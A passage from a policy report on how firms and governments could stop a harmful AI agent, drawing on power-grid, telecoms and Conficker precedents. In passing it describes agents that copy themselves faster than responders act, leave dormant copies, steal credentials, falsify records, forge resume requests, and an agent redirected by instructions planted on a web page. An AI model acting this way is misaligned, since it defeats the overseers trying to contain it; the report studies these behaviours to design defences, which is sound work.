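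Suppose the utility disconnects a data centre that has enough generator fuel for 48 hours. The agent can keep running for that long, or longer if a fuel lorry gets through. At one harmful action a minute, it could take 2,880 such actions in 48 hours. The authorities could send someone to turn off the generators, but anyone with that access could instead turn off only the agent's machines and spare the other customers. A power cut therefore adds little if the operator cooperates, and may take days to work if the operator does not. It is more useful against a small site without generators, provided the authorities know where the site is.

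A power cut can also harm people who have nothing to do with the agent. In July, the sudden fall in demand disturbed voltage well outside Virginia, and grid operators had to stabilise the system. If a government disconnected many data centres at once, grid operators would need warning to reduce generation to match. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* reserves the shutdown of critical infrastructure for incidents that threaten humanity's existence, because losing power could endanger people on life support.

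### Legal obstacles to a power cut

In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. Officials would first have to find the machines. They would then face uncertainty about which authority could order the power cut, and resistance or delay from the institutions that had to carry it out. The researchers also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

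The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but its recent orders do not show whether it could use them to force a computer system to stop. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers intended for wartime and sudden emergencies to prevent utilities from retiring old coal plants. On 30 June 2026, the Department of Energy issued an order allowing major facilities such as data centres to run on backup generation during a heatwave, as reported in BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*. Backup generation can take a data centre off the grid, but its computers keep working.

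In an extreme emergency, officials might act first and deal with the legal questions later, so Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines, where people would still expect the law to apply. Their finding concerns only American authorities, and a country with a state-owned utility or different emergency powers might act faster. Even there, officials with the legal authority to cut the power might not be able to stop the system immediately, because backup generators could keep it running while they had fuel.

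### Copied and published models

Rung 3 assumes that the model provider can reach every running copy. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run the model. If a provider publishes the weights and 10,000 people download them, removing the file prevents further downloads but leaves 10,000 copies. Theft also puts copies beyond the provider's reach, but fewer of them. A downloaded model runs independently of its provider, which helped Hugging Face when it used one to investigate the July intrusion but would equally help an attacker.

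Isolation is also harder when many sites can run the model. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than training sites. A list of the largest training centres would omit many of them. Small models can run on a personal computer, where measures aimed at data centres have no effect.

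Responders have less time to act when an agent can copy itself. Suppose every copy sets up another on a new machine every two hours. One copy becomes eight after six hours. If responders need those six hours to find the copies and obtain an order, and then stop only seven, the remaining copy can replace them all in another six hours. Colgan and colleagues exclude such agents from their analysis because pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than the authorities can find it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that an agent might leave dormant copies that become active when restrictions end. A lack of activity on the network is therefore weak evidence that responders have found every copy.

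Barnett and colleagues propose preventing such copies by securing model weights better and limiting the release of dangerous models. They rate limits on release as technically ready, but they assess feasibility and do not weigh the loss to researchers and firms that depend on open models. They also list models that would run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere, but they rate this idea at low readiness, a grade for measures that lack even working prototypes.

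### Processors that need permission to run

A processor that required periodic authorisation would run only with a licence that expires, as a token does. An authority, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, would issue licences valid for, say, a week. The processor would contain a protected clock and a means of checking the authority's signature. It would stop working when its licence expired and resume when a new one arrived. To stop an agent, the authority would withhold the next licence for the processors the agent was using.

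This approach is attractive because the processor stops by default, so nobody has to find all the agent's credentials or persuade a reluctant data centre operator. A copy of the model would also stop if it ran on such a processor. The agent could not forge a licence without the authority's secret key. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly recommends building cryptographic authorisation into the hardware of autonomous systems, on the grounds that even a very capable AI cannot escape mathematical and physical limits.

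The people who issue the licences have no such protection. An agent might deceive them, or an intruder might steal the key. A weekly licence would also take three and a half days to expire on average, which is far too long for most of the incidents described so far. An hourly licence would cut this to 30 minutes, but an outage of more than an hour at the authority would stop every processor that depended on it, including those used by hospitals.

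The authority would need to know which processors the agent was using. If the agent occupied 64 of the 10,000 processors in a data centre and nobody knew which ones, the authority would have to stop all 10,000. Processors already in use would not have the lock, and buyers abroad might avoid new ones that a foreign government could disable. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they describe would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development. A government could withhold licences from a political opponent or a foreign competitor as easily as from a dangerous agent.

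Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of hardware-based controls on what processors may do as low, but they see no technical obstacle to controls installed at the data centre, including kill switches for individual processors. Data-centre controls would not cover machines kept elsewhere, and they depend on an operator willing to use them or a court able to compel their use. In the case of the agent on leased machines, the operator could use them to disconnect the right processors within minutes of agreeing to act.

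## Agreed shutdown and mutual aid: what telecoms have learned

In the case of the agent on leased machines, the slow part was getting a data centre operator to agree to act. Telephone companies have the same difficulty. They compete for customers but carry one another's calls, so a fault in one network soon affects the next. Over several decades, they and their governments have agreed in advance how to slow traffic, who may ask for a network to be shut down, and what help a company can expect from its rivals when its network fails.

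### Limiting calls to a busy destination

When too many people ring the same place, even the calls that fail take up circuits and processor time across the network before reaching a busy line. Callers then redial, and calls to other places begin to fail too. Exchanges, the switching centres that route calls, therefore refuse the excess calls close to where they start. One method, call gapping, sets a minimum interval between the calls that an exchange will send towards a congested number or area.

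Suppose a radio station giving away concert tickets can answer 20 calls a minute, and 500 exchanges each have 60 callers a minute trying to reach it. Without a limit, the exchanges send 30,000 calls a minute towards the station. If each exchange allows only one call to the station every 30 seconds, they send at most 1,000 a minute. The station still can't answer most of them, but the network carries 97% fewer calls that can't be answered, and people ringing the station's neighbours can get through.

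A gap between calls limits how many get through, but a percentage cut lets more through as demand grows. If the agents that misdirected emails had responded to the 95% cut by retrying ten times as often, ten times as many requests would have got through, while a fixed cap would have let through no more than before.

Call gapping works because the exchange can read the number the caller dialled. A model provider usually cannot tell that a thousand agents are heading for the same wholesaler's portal, and the wholesaler finds out only once the requests have arrived.

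A limit on calls would also hold back emergency callers, such as a fire chief. The United States runs priority services over commercial networks so that emergency and security staff can communicate during congestion, according to *Planning and Preparedness*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. On a mobile phone, an approved user dials a short code before the number, and the call goes ahead of ordinary calls waiting for a free channel. On landlines, priority calls are also exempt from limits such as call gapping.

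Under a related programme, Telecommunications Service Priority, carriers must restore the circuits on a priority list before any others, according to the NTIA, a US telecoms agency. CISA adds that the government authorises no conflicting priority system, so carriers don't have to choose between lists during a disaster. Users enrol in these programmes in advance. An AI provider's essential customers would have to do the same, because an intruder could falsely claim to be an essential customer, such as a hospital.

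### AT&T's failure of January 1990

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network failed because its switches kept recovering from a minor fault.

1. A switch in New York detected a problem, stopped taking calls and sent its neighbours a message to route calls elsewhere.
2. It reset itself within seconds and began sending out calls again. Under software that AT&T had installed the month before, the neighbouring switches treated a new call from New York as the sign that the switch was back.
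3. Each neighbour began to update its records. If a second call from New York arrived about a hundredth of a second later, during the update, a programming error damaged the neighbour's data, and it reset itself as well.
4. When the neighbour came back, its own new calls could knock out the switches around it, including the one in New York.

All 114 switches ran the same software, so spare switches gave little protection. About half the calls on the network failed over about nine hours. Engineers broke the cycle by reducing the messages between switches, which gave the updates time to finish, then returned to the earlier software.

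AI agents that share one model could prolong a failure in a similar way. Suppose the model goes down and 10,000 agents each retry once a second. The provider restarts it with capacity for 2,000 requests a second, and the retries overwhelm it again. If each agent instead waited a random time of up to a minute before retrying, about 167 retries would arrive each second. The provider can't count on its customers to program this delay, so it should also be able to readmit them in groups.

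### Standard Operating Procedure 303

Call gapping leaves most of the network working, but in some emergencies officials have wanted to shut off all mobile service because a phone can set off a bomb. After the London transport bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels without telling the carriers or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a summary from the US president's telecoms advisory committee (NSTAC), acknowledges that the shutdown caused disorder when people most needed to communicate.

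The committee asked for a single process, and on 9 March 2006 the government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303. A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's designee or the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) operations centre may decide to cut service, in a single tunnel or across a metropolitan area. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, described in federal rules as a joint operation of government and the telecoms industry. The centre authenticates the request, asks a fixed series of questions to check whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area. Once the centre determines that the shutdown is no longer needed, it uses a similar process to restore service.

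This arrangement separates the official who wants the shutdown from the office that checks the request. Carriers also need to recognise only one caller, when they might otherwise have to judge calls from any of fifty states. The federal appeals court ruling *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2015) quotes DHS's description of the arrangement as a "voluntary process", so a government that wanted to force an unwilling carrier to take part would need some other legal power. NSTAC's summary mentions no time limit, so a shutdown could in principle last until someone decided to end it.

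The justification for the procedure deserves some caution, because the appeals court wrongly wrote that the London bombers had used mobile phones to detonate their explosives remotely. They set off the bombs by hand, so cutting phone service would not have stopped them. Phones had triggered the Madrid train bombs in 2004, but officials in New York cut phone service in four tunnels on a suspicion drawn from the London attack.

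### San Francisco, and five years of secrecy

On 11 August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, cut mobile service in four of its stations for three hours because it expected a protest. A BART officer had shot and killed Charles Hill in July, and an earlier protest had disrupted several stations without injuring anyone, according to EPIC, a privacy group. BART didn't need the national procedure, because it could switch off the underground equipment itself. Nobody on the platforms could make a call, including to the emergency services. BART later adopted a policy that reserved shutdowns for extraordinary circumstances.

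The shutdown drew attention to Procedure 303, which the public had never seen. In a post for a civil liberties group, Bankston (2012) called the procedure unconstitutional and objected that no judge reviewed a shutdown before or after it happened. EPIC asked DHS for the text in July 2012. DHS at first could not find it, then found it and withheld nearly all of it. EPIC sued and won in November 2013, but the appeals court reversed the decision in February 2015. DHS released some more of the text that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

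DHS argued mainly that publication would reveal how the centre verified callers. An impostor could then pose as an official and block a shutdown, or restore the network while a bomb was still live. The D.C. Circuit accepted this. The danger is real for a procedure that relies on shared questions or passwords, but it doesn't justify hiding the rest of the procedure. A government could publish who may ask for a shutdown, what evidence they need and who reviews it afterwards, and keep only the means of verification secret. With digital signatures, even the verification method can be public, because an impostor would still need the official's secret key.

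### Government internet shutdowns

Some governments cut communications far more often. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted at least 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments and armed groups imposed them during conflicts, protests and elections, and some governments used them to prevent cheating in school exams. The total counts brief local cuts the same as long national ones, so it is better evidence of how readily officials use the power than of how much harm they do.

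The UN human rights office reported in 2022 that network shutdowns had kept people from emergency help and hospitals from reaching their doctors, and that governments often gave little explanation. Shutdowns may also fail to prevent violence. Jan Rydzak's 2019 study of protests in India found that violent protest increased after shutdowns, perhaps because peaceful protest needs more coordination. It is hard to prove that the shutdowns caused the increase, since officials tend to cut service where they already expect violence.

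These shutdowns are a reason to keep any power to stop AI systems narrow. Once officials can switch off a service that most people use, they may do so for purposes the power's designers didn't intend, as when BART cut phone service without a bomb threat and governments cut internet access during exams. An order that names one faulty agent leaves much less room for such uses than an order to withdraw a model from a whole country.

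### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Canada's largest recent telecoms failure began during routine maintenance at Rogers, one of the country's three big carriers, which was upgrading the core network that joined its mobile and home services. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff removed a filter from some of its routers, the machines that direct traffic. Routing data then flooded the core routers, which began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including hospitals and the company that runs Canada's debit payments, and the outage lasted until 7 a.m. the next day. These details come from *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Xona Partners wrote for the telecoms regulator, the CRTC.

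The core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept, though the industry had long recommended one. Rogers had rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the first five phases went well, its risk software downgraded the sixth to low risk, so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval. The sixth phase included a change that the earlier phases had not, so their success was weak evidence that it was safe. An AI deployer makes a similar mistake if it removes checks on an agent because of a good month, when the agent has since been given new tools.

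The failure also cut off engineers' remote access to the routers. The management network they normally used ran over the same core, so Rogers had to send people to the sites. Staff used Rogers phones and could hardly talk to one another until the company sent out SIM cards from other carriers. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. When service returned, engineers limited how quickly phones could register, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again.

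Bell and Telus, the other two big carriers, offered to help, but Rogers could not move its customers to their networks, partly because its central user database was unreachable. Rogers also said that its rivals could not have handled the sudden traffic from more than 10.2 million mobile users, according to MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site.

A phone with no signal from its own carrier can call 911 on any available network. During the Rogers outage, however, the radio masts still worked, so most phones stayed on the Rogers signal even though the network behind the masts could not connect the call. Rogers told the regulator that it had been unable to switch off the radio network, Global News reported. Some calls got through, either over older 2G and 3G equipment or because newer phones were programmed to look for another carrier. 911 callers would have been safer if the radio network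 had failed too. Similarly, an AI provider whose servers accept requests but return nothing useful could keep customers' software from switching to a fallback.

Rogers was also slow to warn others. Its technology chief contacted Bell and Telus at 6 a.m. in case the cause was a cyberattack. Rogers notified the companies that run the 911 networks at 8:39, almost four hours after the failure began, and the CRTC at 11:19. The CRTC has since required carriers to report an outage within two hours, according to Global News.

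### Emergency roaming and mutual assistance

Canada's industry minister gave the carriers 60 days to agree on what each would do in another outage. Twelve companies signed the *Memorandum of Understanding on Telecommunications Reliability*, which the federal industry department (ISED) publishes. It took effect on 9 September 2022, nine weeks after the outage. It covers emergency roaming, in which one carrier's customers use another's network; other help, such as staff, equipment or access to 911 networks; and what a carrier whose network has failed must tell the public and the government.

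A carrier in trouble declares an emergency by phoning a named contact at the company whose help it wants, and the declaration doesn't count until someone answers. The other company confirms by email when the call came and what the caller asked for. Each entry in the contact list includes a phone number on a rival network and an email address that doesn't depend on the contact's employer. A list of Rogers numbers would have been useless on the morning of the Rogers outage. The companies test the list every six months.

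The carrier must first try to restore its own service, and may not declare an emergency for an ordinary fault. It must aim to tell the public within two hours what has failed and whether 911 is affected. To protect the helper, the carrier receiving help must cover outsiders' legal claims against it, unless the helper was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The signatories also promise not to file regulatory complaints over help given in good faith. Both companies report to the government within 30 days of the end of the emergency.

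But no carrier has to add capacity, and each may refuse or withdraw help if it judges that its own customers would suffer. If a national carrier failed completely again, its rivals could fairly say they had no room for 10 million more users. The agreement is therefore most useful for regional failures and for 911. Emergency traffic takes up little capacity, and helpers are to put it ahead of all other wireless traffic.

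Carriers have used mutual aid since. The CRTC's *Emergency Roaming and Mutual Assistance Reports* includes a report from Telus about a lorry that tore down its lines in British Columbia in February 2026. That accident was local and much smaller than the 2022 outage. Xona Partners recommended that Rogers test emergency roaming under the same conditions in which it had failed, with the radio network up and the core down. According to the CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the regulator to Rogers, the company confirmed that it had carried out all the recommended measures.

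The United States chose binding rules, which the FCC (2022), the US telecoms regulator, adopted on 27 June 2022, eleven days before the Rogers outage. The Canadian agreement cites them as a model. They require mobile carriers that run their own networks to allow reasonable roaming during disasters where technically possible, to arrange mutual aid and to keep the public informed. The duties apply when federal authorities activate them for a disaster, whereas in Canada the failing carrier makes the declaration. A software fault alone might therefore not trigger the American rules, though it would fit Canada's definition if it seriously endangered people. But an American carrier cannot leave the arrangement on six months' notice, as a Canadian one can. The Canadian carriers also had an agreement in force sooner, while the FCC was still revising its rules in September 2023, with the changes due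 to take effect in May 2024. Signing was quick partly because the companies left the harder work until afterwards, giving themselves another nine months to negotiate the roaming contracts with one another.

### What AI firms could copy

The shutdown procedure and the aid agreement answer the same practical questions differently.

| | US Procedure 303 | Canadian agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | State or federal security officials | The carrier whose network is failing |
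| How the recipient knows the request is real | A coordinating centre checks it | The caller telephones a listed contact, who confirms by email |
| May the recipient refuse? | The process is voluntary | Yes, if its own customers would suffer |
| How it ends | The centre runs a similar process in reverse | The carrier sends an email, or repairs the fault |
| Review afterwards | None in the published summary | Reports within 30 days |

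AI firms would gain most from a coordinator that already knows whom to call. Twelve carriers can form at most 66 pairs, so pairwise contracts and a shared contact list are enough. The 36 model providers with which Cen and colleagues started their map would form 630 pairs, and the roughly 9,700 organisations on the map would form about 47 million. A retailer with a runaway agent can't have arrangements with everyone its agent might reach, but it could report to one centre that has a contact at each of the larger firms. Like the American centre, the coordinator should check requests and pass them on, but leave the decision to someone else.

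A request to stop an AI system needs at least as much checking as a request to cut off a tunnel. A competitor might fake one, and AI can now imitate a manager's voice on the telephone. Calling back on a number already on file defeats the simplest fakes, and a signed message is better. Each request should name the agent, the measure and the time at which someone will review it. The review shouldn't restart the agent automatically, for the reasons given earlier about timers, but it would prevent a stop from continuing only because nobody remembered to end it.

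The carriers' promises on legal claims are also worth copying. A cloud host that fears a lawsuit will act sooner if it knows beforehand who would pay for a mistaken stop. Promises of capacity are less useful, because rival AI providers may have as little to spare as Bell and Telus did. A deployer should ask how much spare capacity a rival has before relying on it.

The comparison between telecoms and AI is weakest where telecoms depend on licences and common standards. A few carriers hold licences for the airwaves, so a minister could set them a deadline and be fairly confident they would meet it. Most firms that build or use AI agents need no such licence, and some run downloaded models that an agreement among providers would not cover. A phone can also work on a rival's network because both networks follow the same technical standards. A retailer can send its agent's instructions to another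 model, but that model may interpret quantities such as "500" and "cases of twelve" differently, so someone has to test it before it places any orders.

AI agents, unlike routers, may also try to defeat the people repairing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stole credentials and falsified records, so an AI procedure has to allow for an agent that forges a message in its own favour. The Canadian carriers require a telephone call to start emergency roaming but only an email to end it, which is reasonable when a false message would only cut off some help. But a false message to resume could put a stopped agent back to work, so the firms should require stronger proof to lift a stop than to impose one.

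## Running a joint response among AI firms

The Canadian carriers wrote their agreement after their networks were working again, but the internet companies and researchers who fought the Conficker worm in early 2009 had to organise during the attack. Conficker, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, had appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. The group could not compel anyone to help, and AI firms would start from much the same position today.

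### The Conficker Working Group

Each day, every infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses, each a string of random letters with an ending such as .com, and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list, and so could have sent the machines new instructions by registering just one of the addresses.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for DHS, describes how researchers took the worm apart and calculated its lists of addresses in advance. They asked the registries, which manage endings such as .com and .org, to block the addresses before the worm's author could register them. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees. By 12 February 2009, the group had secured every address for the next ten days.

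The author replied with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day under 116 domain endings from 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate. It was also making mistakes with the shorter lists. On 10 and 17 March it overlooked two addresses, and more machines picked up the new version, which eventually reached nearly a million.

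The longer list was much harder to block, even with a small error rate. If the group had a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking each address, it would miss about one every 40 days with 250 addresses a day, but about five a day with 50,000. Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so about 1% of those machines would have contacted any one missed address that day.

The group blocked all the addresses on 1 April, and nothing happened that day. A week later, the author installed fake security software on some infected machines through direct connections between them, which the blocks did not affect. The Rendon Group reports that nearly everyone it interviewed thought the effort had kept the author from controlling the network of infected machines. This is only moderate evidence of success, because all 15 interviewees were members of the group that blocked the addresses and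 nobody knows what the author had planned.

Cleaning the machines went much worse. About seven million were still infected in October 2009, according to ICANN's own account, *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million were still infected after six years. They saw no evidence that the leading national clean-up campaigns had made a difference (The Register, 2015).

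The coalition could work without legal powers because the registries controlled every address the worm might try. Some registries still demanded a court order first, and Piscitello points out that losing a day matters when the list of addresses changes daily. The US government contributed little. One participant described its role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge" (Route Fifty, 2011).

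### Eight steps for a joint stop

Suppose somebody has planted instructions on a wholesaler's web page, and the kettle agent has started sending deposits to a fraudster. The retailer, the model provider, the cloud host and the payments firm can each stop part of this. They could respond as follows.

1. **Name a lead.** The firm that raises the alarm should lead until another firm explicitly takes over. The agent's owner has the most control, but it may not yet know that the agent is its own, as in July. The lead keeps track of the work, while each firm still decides about its own systems. Without a lead, two firms may give conflicting instructions, or each may assume that the other has called the bank.
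2. **Open a channel that the affected systems cannot read.** OpenAI's agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, so an intruder might read the plan to remove it. A firm's own AI assistant could be another leak if it summarises staff messages and runs on the affected model. The Conficker group's mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was among them. A small telephone conference, with separate accounts for documents, is safer.
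3. **Agree on the facts.** The firms need one page with times in UTC, account names, hostnames and a clear division between what they know and what they suspect. Even names cause trouble: Conficker researchers used the letter C for two different versions of the worm.
4. **Give each stopping site an owner.** This should be a named person who can act at once, with a deputy. Some of ICANN's contact details were wrong, and others led to people with no authority to act for their registry.
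5. **Fix the sequence.** Some stops destroy evidence or warn other agents. If several agents can exchange messages, the firms should stop them all at an agreed time.
6. **Authenticate each request.** A cloud host that freezes a server on the strength of an email can expect fake emails.
7. **Confirm that every stop took effect.** The person who carried it out may have frozen the wrong server or missed a copy.
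8. **Preserve the logs.** This has to begin with the first call, because many systems delete old records automatically. The firms should also record their own decisions. Piscitello says nobody formally tracked actions during the Conficker response, which made it hard to reconstruct later.

The Rendon Group recommends a leadership team with a formal decision process and two or three paid staff to track the work. It also recommends consensus without a hierarchy, so that the group can adapt quickly. These recommendations are in tension. A sensible compromise is to seek consensus on the plan but let each owner stop a harmful action without waiting for agreement.

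### Copying the logs before or after the stop

Revoking the agent's credentials is usually the right first step. But suppose the kettle agent's program ends when its login fails, and the cloud host then automatically deletes the server and its records. Copying the records first would take 20 minutes, during which the agent would keep sending a $400 deposit every two minutes.

| Sequence | Further deposits lost | Evidence kept |
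|---|---|---|
| Revoke, then copy | None | None from the server |
| Copy, then revoke | 10, or $4,000 | All of it |
| Freeze the server within a minute, revoke, then copy | At most one, or $400 | Everything up to the freeze |
| Hold the payments, copy, then revoke | None | All of it, including what the agent tries next |

Holding the payments is best here if the payments firm answers at once and can hold them without notifying the agent program. Otherwise, the cloud host should freeze the server. Some delay is justified to preserve the records, because they may contain the names of other victims or show where the planted instructions came from.

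If the agent were publishing patients' medical records instead of sending deposits, and nobody could freeze the server, the firms should revoke the credentials immediately and accept the loss of evidence. They can avoid most of this dilemma by continuously copying the logs to a store that the agent cannot change.

### Proving that a request is genuine

To sign a message digitally, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key received beforehand. If someone changes "freeze server 12" to "freeze server 13" after signing, the check fails. Conficker accepted only instructions with a valid signature, but Piscitello found that the people fighting it did not consistently sign or encrypt sensitive messages.

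A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. An agent that had stolen the key could sign a false request, so the key should be kept on a separate device that signs only when a person presses a button. An attacker could also stop a healthy server by resending a genuine request from last month. Each request should therefore carry a unique number and an expiry time, and the recipient should reject any request that has expired or repeats an earlier number.

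For a measure that affects many customers, the recipient could require signatures from two people at different firms. This takes longer, especially if one of them is asleep. To avoid the delay, a cloud host could freeze one server for 15 minutes on a single signature and require the second before extending the freeze. This would let the host act on a real request immediately while limiting the damage from a false one.

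### Confirming the stop

The best check comes from a different firm. If the retailer revokes a credential, the wholesaler should confirm that its portal now rejects it. If the cloud host freezes the server, the payments firm should confirm that no more deposits are arriving.

A lack of new deposits is convincing evidence that the agent has stopped only if it lasts long enough. Suppose the deposits had been arriving at random, on average one every two minutes. Even if the agent were still running, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none for two minutes, a 5% chance for six minutes, and a 1% chance for about nine. The firms should also keep watching until every old token has expired and the agent's next normal start time has passed, which for the kettle agent means waiting until the following morning. In July, OpenAI needed six extra days to find the last version of its research models.

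### What AI firms have in place

AI firms have some arrangements for a joint response, but most are for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large model providers founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face was not a member at the time, so a similar agreement in July 2026 might have connected OpenAI with its competitors but not with Hugging Face, the victim.

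The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, modelled on those that banks and power companies already use to exchange warnings. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. Trusted systems for sharing information and incident reports ranked second in importance, which suggests that existing arrangements were not meeting the need. Response playbooks ranked third in cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

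In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for AI incidents. It explains what companies should report and how the agency will handle that information, but participation is voluntary. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents on AI and found that none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), goes further on containment. It judges a system by how well its operators can observe it and how precisely they can control it. In one of its invented cases, a planted instruction makes a factory's planning agent ship goods in the middle of the night. The developer insists the model is normal, the agent's supplier calls it an unexpected command, and the factory never learns the cause. In the institute's preferred version, the factory has records of the agent's behaviour and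 its connections to other software, and the system blocks only the shipping order.

The institute also wants an early warning network among organisations and a common response protocol that specifies what to stop, how to isolate it and how to recover. These are still proposals, and the institute has left implementation guides for later. It also suggests letting an AI "incident judge" infer the cause and choose the smallest adequate measure. That could save minutes, but it needs particular caution because an agent that falsified its records, as some did in July, might mislead the judge. Staff should be able to impose a broader stop than the judge recommends.

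### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An incident can also cross a border between governments that distrust each other. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. The channel was not yet finished in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

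*США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's account of the speech, adds that each country would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Such notice would help only after someone had traced the incident. A victim that can't identify an intruder, like Hugging Face in July, needs to be able to ask "Is this yours?", and a government may be reluctant to answer.

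The governments would also need information to share. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary, that companies in neither country currently supply it. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report them, but it is not a regulator. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies.

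The response to the Conficker worm is somewhat encouraging, because the Chinese registry agreed to block the worm's addresses soon after a public holiday ended. But the registry kept its data on infected machines to itself, and attempts to share such data between China and the United States caused conflict in the response group. A channel may therefore work better if a government can ask the other side to stop something without requesting its records.

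### Reporting deadlines

Several laws now require firms to report AI incidents. The last column below shows how many harmful actions an agent could take before the reporting deadline, at one a minute.

| Law | Incident | Deadline | Actions before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 1,440 |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 21,600 |
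| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 4,320 |
| EU AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2,880 |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days | 14,400 |
| EU AI Act | Most other serious incidents | 15 days | 21,600 |

The two state laws apply to developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU deadlines in the table cover high-risk systems, for which the main duties now begin in December 2027 at the earliest. A separate, voluntary EU code gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

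The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours, and only the 24-hour and two-day limits are shorter than that. Even these would have made no difference, because they run from when a firm learns of the incident. OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended. SB 53 might not have required a report, since most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

The reports also go mainly to public authorities, which may have no means of stopping the agent. The EU AI Act has a more useful duty for this purpose, which requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the system's provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A similar duty to warn any firm whose systems an agent is attacking, within minutes of identifying it, would do more to limit the damage than a shorter deadline for the official report. The 15-day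 report would still be useful for learning what went wrong.

### Why firms stay silent

A firm that circulates a list of suspicious hostnames may find that one of them is its own. It then has to explain this to customers, regulators and perhaps a court, so its lawyers may advise it to say nothing until it is certain. One remedy is to bar courts and regulators from treating a warning as an admission of fault if the firm gave it promptly. The protection should cover only the warning, because a firm that left a server open should still answer for that.

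Under competition law, AI firms take less risk in sharing technical warnings than in acting on them together. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. An agreement among rival model providers to cut off the same customer is riskier because it can resemble a boycott. The coordinator should therefore pass on the evidence, let each provider decide separately whether to act, and keep prices and product plans out of the call. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American firms that share threat information under its conditions, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in 2025 and then revived it only for short periods.

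Contracts can also hinder a joint response. After Conficker, ICANN created a procedure that lets a registry request a waiver of a contract term while it deals with a security threat, even if it has already acted. An AI provider's contract could likewise excuse a brief stop made in good faith during a declared incident.

Firms can check whether they hold the same stolen credentials, without revealing them, by exchanging hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. The same credential always gives the same hash, but working backwards from a hash to a long random credential is impractical. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face held some of the same stolen credentials, and comparing hashes could have shown this before either firm shared the originals. The method is less safe for hostnames, because an outsider can guess likely names and compare their hashes.

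Other information needs a trusted holder. The Conficker group stored its data at Georgia Tech, which its commercial members regarded as neutral, and some companies restricted how other members could use the data they contributed. Members still argued over who could speak to the press. The Rendon Group recommends settling the rules on data use and credit early. The AI Safety Institute proposes sharing only the minimum necessary information and agreeing beforehand on how to correct false alarms.

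### Joint exercises

In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises in which officials and companies talked through simulated AI incidents, and it used the results to write its playbook. Discussions like these can reveal a missing telephone number or a disagreement over who should lead, but not whether a wholesaler's portal rejects a revoked token.

To rehearse a joint response, the firms could run a harmless agent that places dummy orders through their systems and, without warning, ask staff to stop it. They should measure the time from the first alert to the last dummy order and check whether the logs survived. The exercise should include a forged request to let the agent resume, sent while everyone is busy.

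## A stop ordered by a government: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A joint response works only if the firms agree that something needs to be stopped. In June 2026, the US government wanted Anthropic to withdraw a new model, but Anthropic thought the danger was too small to justify a withdrawal. The government then imposed export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The order covered only foreign users, but within hours nobody outside the company could use the model.

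### Three days on sale

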